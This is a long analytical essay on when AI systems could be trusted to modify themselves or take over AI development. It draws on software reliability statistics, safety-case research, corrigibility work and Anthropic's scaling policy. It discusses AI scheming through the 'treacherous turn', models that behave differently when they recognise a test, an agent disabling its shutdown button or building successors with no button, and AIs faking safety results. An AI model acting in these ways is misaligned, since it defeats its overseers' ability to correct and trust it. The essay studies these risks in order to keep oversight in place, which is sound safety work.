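Engineers faced this problem earlier with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (This is the rule of three again: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million.) That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To have a good chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years.

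More common failures are much easier to test for. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. Doing the same for reported crashes would take one month.

If an agent that changes its own code goes a long time without breaking a test, that is little evidence about whether it will one day remove a safeguard from the training process, because the two failures may have nothing in common. Using common failures to predict rare ones is fairly reasonable for cars, because many of the things that cause a minor crash can also cause a fatal one.

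Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. AI companies can run a great many copies of a model, but this shortens the wait only if all the copies are the same version.

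Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles only one input a month in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same standard in 16 days. A company could likewise replay years of an agent's decisions in a few days. But somebody has to check whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it. Checking a change to how a model trains could take weeks.

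Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the program has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, three clean days give a 50% chance of three more, but only about a 9% chance of 30 more.

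Most people do have some prior opinion, and good reasons for trusting a program can improve these odds a lot. But when the standard is very high, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a company wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The company essentially has to believe that the program meets this standard before testing starts.

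The same arithmetic applies to severe failures in self-modification. If a company wants no more than a 1% chance of a disastrous change over the next year, it needs 300 clean years under the rule of three. Making more changes per day doesn't help, because it also creates more chances for failure in the coming year.

The evidence is even weaker for successor models, because there are so few of them. Littlewood and Strigini also considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a training method has produced ten safe models in a row, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of being safe, and few people would accept a 1 in 12 chance of an unsafe one. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new product resembles the earlier ones.

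### Each accepted change alters the system

The assumption that an agent's past record predicts its future behavior is especially doubtful for self-modification. An agent that proposes new wording for status messages is the same agent at change 3,000 as at change 1, but if each accepted change rewrites the agent's own instructions, tools or weights, 2,999 changes have altered it by the time it proposes number 3,000. On the strictest view, only that last proposal counts toward the current agent's record.

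Most edits change very little about how an agent behaves, so discarding its whole record after every edit would be too strict. But it is hard to know how much of the old record still applies. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are for this purpose. A measure for two versions of a model whose weights nobody can read would be at least as hard to produce.

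Fixing a bug in a program can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. Engineers have to run the program for a long time again to be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the repair. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make things worse as to make them better. Butler and Finelli also warned that testing becomes harder if the failure rate changes over time.

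Littlewood and Strigini accepted that trust can grow through a series of small improvements if the parts interact in simple ways and each improvement runs long enough to build up a convincing record. An agent that adopts 1,000 changes a day runs each new version for less than a minute and a half, on average, before changing it again.

A record can also go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should rest on current evidence about both the agent and its operating conditions. For example, the coding agent's rule for skipping tests could become unsafe when the company changes its release schedule.

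### Good behaviour under observation

An approval record covers only what a system did while people were checking, so it contains no evidence about what the system does once approval is no longer required.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, which he called the "treacherous turn", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, a system has goals that its developers would reject, and it understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. While it is too weak to stop them, the best way for it to pursue those goals is to behave well. A system that shares its developers' goals also behaves well, so the developers can't tell from good behaviour which kind they have. The two behave differently only once the first is strong enough, or unsupervised enough, to act on its real goals.

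A clean record is no evidence of whether a system is deceptive if a deceptive system would produce one just as reliably as an honest system. In that case, developers who thought there was a 1% chance that a system was deceiving them should still think 1% after 3,000 clean changes, or after 3 million. A published rule that grants autonomy after 3,000 clean changes would also let a deceptive system work out how long to wait.

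This argument doesn't show that such systems are likely. A system would need lasting goals of its own, a good understanding of its situation, and enough consistency to avoid a slip over thousands of changes. It would also probably try something like this before it was good at it, so people can reasonably hope to catch early, clumsy attempts. But developers who then train the behaviour away may only teach the system to recognise when it is being watched. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published in September 2025. In that work, training that reduced covert behaviour also made models more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

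A clean record can mislead even if the AI has no hidden plan, as long as it behaves differently, for any reason, in situations that look like tests. Current models are fairly good at recognising such situations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These figures measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

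Models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a different evaluation, an Anthropic model said it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. The two evaluations aren't directly comparable, but if a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it thinks the situation is real.

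The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognize a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that recognition had little effect on openly available reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model refuse more requests. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and overall, suspicion didn't seem to affect outcomes systematically.

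This uncertainty already affects real assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether an AI has earned more autonomy. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test and badly in all real use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. If half of the observations come from tests and half from real use, both models score 50%, so the average can't distinguish them however much data is collected. An approval record is even less informative than that average, because it only covers behavior that was being watched.

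### How to make a record worth more

These objections are much weaker for small, frequent changes. Kalra and Paddock's figures for crashes and injuries show that a test of a few months can reveal a lot about failures that happen often. If an agent makes a kind of change hundreds of times a day, and the company can quickly spot and easily undo the faulty ones, the record grows fast and covers the failures that matter for that kind of change. A treacherous system would also have little to gain from such changes.

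A company can make the record more informative by counting each kind of change separately. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 clean changes, of which 2,990 reworded status messages and 10 altered its rules for testing. All 3,000 together give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but the ten changes to testing rules are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%. *Soei* grants autonomy by class of task for this reason, and *PegasusAI Studio* lets agents read files and edit the user's own working directories freely while a person still approves writes elsewhere. Somebody other than the agent should decide which class a change belongs to, because otherwise the agent could label a risky change as routine.

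Once a company stops reviewing changes, it learns about faults only when they cause visible trouble, so a clean record means very little. Random audits can address this. If the company audits 5% of 1,000 daily changes, it collects 3,000 audited changes in 60 days, enough for a clean record to keep the upper bound on the fault rate at about 1 in 1,000 if the auditors notice every fault. It should choose which changes to audit after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't tell which ones people will examine. While the audits continue, the agent then has a reason to treat every change as if someone might check it, but this doesn't show what it would do if they ended. Audits also come too late for changes that nobody can undo.

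After a major modification, such as a new underlying model, the count should go back to zero. *Soei* would demote an agent once its measured results got worse, but a reset applies before any decline shows up. If an agent makes a certain kind of change 1,000 times a day, it takes only three days to reach the same bound again. A reset is a much bigger setback for rare changes. If an agent proposes a certain kind of change five times a week and the company replaces the model every eight weeks, the record never gets beyond 40 changes, and the upper bound never falls below about 7%. A company in that position has to keep a reviewer or find some other kind of evidence.

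### What a record can license

A company can put the upper bound on the failure rate into the earlier formula for the value of a review. As before, a good change is worth +1 and a bad one −100. If a clean, properly counted record puts the bound at 1 in 1,000, the reviewer who catches 60% of bad changes adds at most 0.06 per change (0.001 × 0.6 × 100). The company can then reasonably stop requiring approval for that kind of change if each review costs more than 6% of the value of a good change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) would call the engineer an observer instead of an approver. She still needs audits and a way to reverse any bad changes she finds, because the permission depends on a failure rate that may change.

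Now suppose a bad change does as much harm as 100,000 good changes do good. With the same record, the same reviewer could be worth as much as 60 good changes per proposal, and removing her would be reckless unless other evidence had shown that the failure rate was far below 1 in 1,000. Changes to training code, the approval gate and successor models can belong in this category. A clean record on such changes is still useful, because a single fault would be a strong reason to tighten control. But it can't justify dropping approval for them, and neither can a much longer record on status messages. Dropping approval would take evidence about why the severe failure won't happen, such as an understanding of the system's goals, or controls that would contain the damage.

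## What would justify handing AI development over to AI?

Handover is the decision to let AI systems direct AI development, including its safety work, without human approval of each step. It goes much further than letting an agent reword its status messages without review. After a handover, an AI would choose which model to train next, write the training code, design the safety tests and judge from the results whether the new model should replace it. The AI would then run most of the checks that a company could otherwise use to catch the AI's mistakes.

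Handover can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose agents finish 5,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. That is the daily output of 2,500 full-time researchers. An engineer who still clicked "approve" before each release couldn't tell whether the agents had faked the safety results.

A good case for handover has to show that the AI is competent, meaning it can do the work at least as well as the people it replaces, and trustworthy, meaning it would do so even when nobody can check. These need different evidence. A model that solves a hard, unfamiliar research problem has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it is being tested.

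### When could AI do the work without people?

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, has proposed three milestones based on how much slower work in a field would become without people. In farming, for example, output would fall to zero, because tractors still need people to run them. AI research reaches adequacy when it would continue at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow it down more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

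The figures below are invented to show the differences. In each case, people and AI working together make 100 units of progress a year.

| Milestone | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

At parity, removing the people in this example would still reduce progress by 70%, so parity is a poor reason to remove them. The blog post defines "full automation" more strictly, as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Its author thought that agents working alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but wouldn't have been shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to an AI that could barely do it.

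Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. That figure doesn't show where the company is on this scale, because the other 74% could include a few decisions without which the rest of the work would stop.

These milestones also measure only the speed of progress. If a company's safety researchers contribute 2% of its measured progress, firing them would reduce that progress by only 2%, even if they were the only people likely to notice that a new training method was dangerous. Competence at safety work therefore needs its own test. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, suggests aiming for AI that matches top human experts at safety research and at managing the situation generally, which includes anticipating problems and making good strategic decisions when there is little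 feedback.

A company could test some of this by leaving two years of safety research out of a model's training data and checking whether the model reaches the same results. This would be expensive and would cover only problems that people have already solved. But it would be much better evidence than a high score on a programming benchmark.

### Taking an AI's word for it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of argument it could contain: that an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe, which they call deference. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will probably rely on inability, an argument that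 fails once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn to deference when AI systems become too complex for people to assess.

The deference argument has three premises:

1. The AI advisers can judge the safety of AI systems at least as reliably as the people who would otherwise decide.
2. The advisers consistently give their best judgement.
3. They judge that the new system is safe.

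Clymer and colleagues think the first premise should be easy to verify by watching the advisers work. The advisers would need to show expertise in machine learning and safety, and good calibration, meaning that events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. This seems optimistic for catastrophes, since there are too few past catastrophes to check the advisers' predictions against.

The second premise is harder to justify. One approach is to find an adviser's beliefs inside the model and compare them with what it says, but nobody had definitively located a language model's beliefs when Clymer and colleagues wrote. Another is to ask several advisers, argue that they are unlikely to all make the same mistake unless they are scheming (deception of the kind in Bostrom's treacherous turn), and then rule out scheming. The evidence against scheming could be that the advisers lack the abilities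 it requires, or that they can't do the necessary reasoning without writing it down where people can read it.

Agreement among advisers is much weaker evidence that a system is safe if they share blind spots. Suppose three advisers each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous systems. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve a dangerous system only 0.1% of the time. If half of each adviser's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share, all three will approve one about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. Advisers built from the same model could easily share that many of their mistakes.

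The weakest premise is that good judgement in tests carries over to the real question. Developers can grade an adviser's answers only when they can work out the right answer themselves, but they need the adviser most when they can't, for example when the evidence is thousands of pages of new research. Clymer and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, in which trusted AIs help to build and assess slightly more capable ones. Each step is easier to justify because it is small, but the AIs have to remain trustworthy through every step.

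### Is being safer than people enough?

An AI might not have to be perfect to justify a handover, because the people it would replace aren't perfect either. They leak secrets, make mistakes and approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers usually did. If AI agents are more trustworthy than those people and more capable in every way that matters for the job, replacing the people should make development safer.

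For a short job, the evidence that agents are trustworthy could be that they behave more safely than people in tests, provided that the tests resemble the job and the agents aren't scheming. Good behaviour usually carries over to similar situations unless something exploits the differences between them. But no test closely resembles a job that includes years of research, so the case for trusting agents with a long job has to be made by induction. If the agents start out keeping themselves safe as well as people would, then part of their work is to make sure they still do so at the next step, and the same applies at every later step.

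The induction can fail if all the agents go wrong at the same time. If they are copies of one model, a bad idea that persuades one may persuade them all, whereas a human overseer might notice it spreading. So the agents would need to be about as different from one another as people are, but companies normally run many copies of the same model.

The comparison also has to cover all the decisions the AI would make. If each decision is as likely to be disastrous as a person's, but the AI makes 100 times as many a year, we should expect 100 times as many disasters a year. Handover may well be safer than having a few exhausted engineers nominally supervise thousands of agents, but it is much harder to show that it is safer than slowing development until people can keep up.

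A company could add other layers of protection. It could have the agents check one another, so that several would have to misbehave at once to cause harm, though this becomes less reliable as they get better at coordinating. It could reward them for catching each other's faults, if it has evidence that they respond to rewards as people do. Or it could have supervised agents study whether to hand over AI development, continuing until more work seems unlikely to change the answer, while people read samples of the logs. This last option is appealing because people would still be supervising when the evidence came in, but it works only if they can spot bad research in a sample.

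### Can people tell good safety research from bad?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defends the smaller first step of building an AI that can safely match or exceed top human experts at all the thinking involved in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He calls this AI an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that a start-up builds first. He argues that building it is no harder than having people build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) directly, because people who could do that could also build the weaker system, which would then help them with the rest.

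Reaching this step doesn't imply handing development over to AI. People could still evaluate the research while it continues, and intervene only when they find a problem. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. So a company could get most of the speed that automation offers while keeping people in a supervisory role.

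A case for handing AI development over to AI would have to show that people can evaluate the AI's research, that the AI isn't scheming (or that they can get good research from it anyway), and that they have enough time, computing power and staff. Carlsmith thinks failure is plausible on all three, but that there is a real chance of success.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Alignment involves a lot of normal science, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest. But it also involves conceptual questions, such as whether results from today's models apply to much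 more capable ones, and experts disagree about which existing work is good. Research on making AI more capable has far more number-go-up work, so AI may be able to take it over first. A commenter on the essay adds that people can ultimately check this research against measures like revenue, but have to judge alignment for themselves.

Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise AI, detect scheming and predict how models behave on tasks that nobody can grade. People could then use the results to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual work.

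The weakest premise is again the step from work that people can check to work they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this plan could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no AI is scheming. An AI could make an honest mistake that its human reviewers would also make. This matters because a developer that had ruled out scheming might think it had dealt with the main problem.

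### Does trustworthiness pass to the next generation?

All these arguments eventually depend on trustworthiness surviving from one generation of AI to the next. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made this an explicit requirement in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. It must not manipulate them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. When it modifies itself or creates other agents, it must also preserve people's ability to correct it, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

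They show how hard this is with a simple model. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent pursues its ordinary goal. If they do, it gets a fixed payoff for shutting down. Suppose ordinary operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance they press the button.

- If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone gives an average of 7. Disabling it at a cost of 1 gives 9, so the agent disables it.
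- If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone gives an average of 15. Making sure that someone presses it gives 20, so the agent might do something alarming on purpose.
- If shutting down is also worth 10, the agent gains nothing by interfering.

The equal payoffs remove the agent's incentive to interfere with the button but don't make it care about keeping the button. If the payoff depends only on whether the agent itself shuts down, the agent loses nothing by building a successor with no button. Soares and colleagues list five conditions a solution must meet, including that the agent builds successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. They knew of no solution that met all five.

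Today's language models don't maximise an explicit formula like this one, so the calculation doesn't show that they would disable a button. But the requirement still applies to them. A model might sincerely accept correction and still treat its successor's willingness to accept correction as a design feature it can trade for better performance. A company would need evidence about what the model builds as well as how it behaves. For example, it could have the model design the training of a small successor and then test whether that successor accepts correction.

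Greenblatt hopes that AIs can become more trustworthy over generations. In what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first AIs could then have some flaws, as long as each generation corrected more of them than it introduced.

Suppose a model starts with a flaw score of 10, and each generation passes on 80% of its flaws and adds 1. The score falls towards 5 and stays there. If each generation instead passes on 110%, because flawed models introduce further flaws, and still adds 1, the score reaches about 125 after 20 generations. The first model is equally flawed in both cases, so testing it thoroughly wouldn't show which case applied. Developers would need to know how well it finds and corrects flaws in its successors, and whether it would recognise its own flaws as flaws.

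Greenblatt says it is unclear how this basin works, how easy it would be to reach, or whether it exists, though he is fairly confident that something like it does. His tentative personal estimate is that, given a good start, the AIs would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over competing projects and other dangers. Most of the difficulty is in getting that good start.

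Keeping successors trustworthy also takes work that could have gone into making them more capable. Greenblatt calls this work a tax. A 100% tax means it equals the work on capabilities, so a company with fixed resources would advance half as fast as a rival that skipped it. He thinks the tax could be anywhere from negligible to far more than 100%.

His proposed evidence is mostly behavioural. Developers would first rule out anything that makes tests misleading, including scheming, tampered training data and models that behave differently because they recognise a test. They would then build tests of alignment and competence, and improve the AI until it did well on them without overfitting. For most of the essay, he assumes the first step is already done, which he says is a large fraction of the difficulty. This assumption is the plan's weakest premise, because current models are already fairly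 good at telling tests from real use.

Greenblatt says a rushed handover would involve huge risks and that more time for safety work would be highly preferable. If there is no more time, he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option left. In that case, he thinks developers should hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Developers could also hand over some tasks earlier and keep people in charge of the rest.

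### Accepting oversight until people can trust the AI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Its summary of those values starts with being "broadly safe", which means that Claude shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". Anthropic expects to give AI more autonomy step by step as people come to trust it more.

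The company argues that little is lost when a model with good values and good judgement defers to people, because deferring should rarely be disastrous. If the model's values are flawed in a way nobody has noticed, its acceptance of oversight gives people a chance to find and fix the flaw. Developers can't yet reliably tell which kind of model they have, so the company concludes that they should ask both kinds to defer.

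Let p be the probability that the model is seriously flawed. Suppose holding back a good model costs 1, a flawed model left alone does 1,000 in damage, and oversight would prevent half of that. Deference is then worth its cost if:

p × 500 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true whenever p is above about 0.2%. With today's evidence, it would be hard to be confident that p is lower.

The obvious objection is that oversight can hold back a trustworthy AI, perhaps for years, because its developers can't tell that it is trustworthy. This objection gets stronger as AI improves. If holding back a good model means losing 50, because it could be curing diseases that people can't, deference is worthwhile only when p is above about 9%. The comparison therefore supports oversight now but gives no reason to keep it forever, and better ways of finding out what a model values would help both the developer and a model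 that deserved more freedom. It also doesn't settle what evidence would establish trust, though a long clean record isn't enough on its own.

A model might also accept the argument today and reject it later. If it defers because its values could be flawed, it may stop deferring once it becomes convinced that they aren't, and a model with flawed values could become convinced of this too. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion titled *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer training models simply to follow instructions, because they worry that a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it should override human control for the greater good. A model without such goals has less reason to do so, but it also has less reason to refuse instructions from a dangerous person.

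The constitution describes what training aims for, so its existence isn't evidence that training succeeded. Claude saying that it accepts oversight isn't much evidence either, since a scheming model that knew the document would say the same.

### The case for keeping people in the work

Some researchers think handover is the wrong goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), a position paper from Meta's AI research group, Weston and Foerster argue for building AI that does research with people, which they call co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse results together, each making the other more capable. Weston and Foerster claim this would be faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone.

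The argument for speed is that people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI isn't yet ready to do all of the research. Models also tend to gain the skills that companies train them for. Companies have put a lot of effort into coding, so similar effort on research collaboration, including new benchmarks to measure it, should make models better at that too.

Weston and Foerster's evidence is historical, and their paper reports no experiments. They point out that major advances have combined new data with new methods, as when the neural network AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Human researchers found these combinations after a lot of work and many dead ends, so anything that makes research easier should help them find the next one sooner. This is good evidence that people have been essential to AI research so far and that better research tools would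 help, but not that a mixed team would beat AI alone, because no AI capable of running the research existed to compare with.

The claim that human involvement speeds up research is plausible before parity, harder to defend afterwards, and false by definition at supremacy. Weston and Foerster expect AI eventually to surpass people at every measurable task, and they expect co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. But they want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. Once people slow the research down, the case for keeping them involved has to rest on safety, or on the view that people should decide their own future even if it takes longer.

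The safety argument for involving people at every step is that they have more chances to steer. This is more convincing than the argument for speed, and it fits the evidence that people who let AI do their work understand it less well. An engineer who helped design an experiment is better placed to notice a bad result than one who sees only a request for approval. But this works only if she keeps up. If the AI does 99% of the thinking and then explains it to her, she is again approving work she doesn't understand.

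Greenblatt worries that companies will put off handover because it sounds frightening, but continue to build more capable AI. They would eventually hand over to a system that was harder to check than the one they had refused to trust. Co-improvement would have to avoid this problem, so keeping people in charge works best with some limit on how capable the AI becomes. *Keep The Future Human*, which argues against building AI that is both autonomous and superhuman, suggests combining limited AI components with ordinary software. The combined system could be very capable, but no single part could do the whole job, and people could still monitor how the parts work together.

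## How do AI companies decide how much to let AI do?

For now, AI companies mostly set their own limits on how much of their research AI may do. Their published safety policies tie precautions to what their models can do, including whether they can speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy deserves the closest look because the company said in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold for that ability. These policies are fairly clear about when a company should add safeguards, but give much less guidance on when it may stop asking people to approve changes.

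### A threshold based on speed

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company can reach its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

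- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automating research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

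Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company trains with 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only tripled, the company would have to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years. As an example of two years' progress, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that in late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours.

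Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explains that the February version could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling progress. The company ruled out that reading in April. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

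The July change makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of rapid recursive self-improvement, but the speed of progress doesn't show how much authority people have given up. A company could meet the second test while its engineers carefully approve every change that AI proposes, if the proposals are good enough to double the pace of progress. Another company could let AI adopt most changes with no human decision and meet neither test, because a chip shortage keeps progress at its old pace and its models still can't replace a few key researchers.

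### What crossing the threshold requires

For this stage, Anthropic plans, among other things, ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, drawing on studies of the model's internal workings, and it wants its staff to become better at finding holes in its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

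Anthropic's closest plan to human approval is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, training that departs from Claude's published constitution, and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This would help catch unauthorised training runs, which are never submitted for approval. But logging a change doesn't prevent it from going ahead. At best, people would be on the loop, and they would depend on AI to identify what they should examine.

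Most of these plans come from a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

Anthropic's rules for external review are firmer. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers models past the threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge its conclusions, at least one outside organisation must review an unredacted version. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, including over whether the redactions were justified, but they can't block the company's decisions.

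Anthropic also makes much more demanding recommendations for what every developer should do at this point. A developer should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since they may have done much of the research behind it. This is close to the case for handover sought in the previous section. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

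Anthropic's policy requires human approval only for high-level decisions. A named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. That officer and the chief executive approve each risk report, and the board and the trust must approve it too if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway. The policy doesn't require a person to accept each change an AI proposes, so it has no rule about when that approval can stop. Anthropic could move a research team from approving every change to watching a dashboard without amending the policy.

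Anthropic might have to report the move, though. Its risk reports must cover any model it uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model may already be in use when those 30 days begin. A month's delay may not matter much if the company can reverse the change, but a model that helps to train its successor could pass on its flaws in that time.

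### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The company removed that commitment in a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

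Anthropic's current policy replaces the pledge with promises that depend on what competitors are doing. The promises apply once Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the first also applies when Anthropic is about to cross it.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
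| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| Competitors are close behind, and some of them can't show this | No promise to delay, though it may choose to |

The last row probably describes the present situation best, since several companies are racing to automate AI research and nobody has shown that all of them have the risks under control. A pause would also set Anthropic back the most in that situation, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises don't cover.

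*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the old pledge was never as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, asks whether the company broke promises, and whether it benefited from people's reactions to them in the meantime.

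The competition argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. But it amounts to conceding that a voluntary pledge is weak evidence of what a company will do once keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, and that applies equally to the new promises. The timing also weakens the defence, because two weeks before the rewrite Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research.

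### What METR found inside the company

A threshold based on speed is only useful if somebody can measure speed, and Anthropic's first attempts under the new policy were not very convincing. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It called the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

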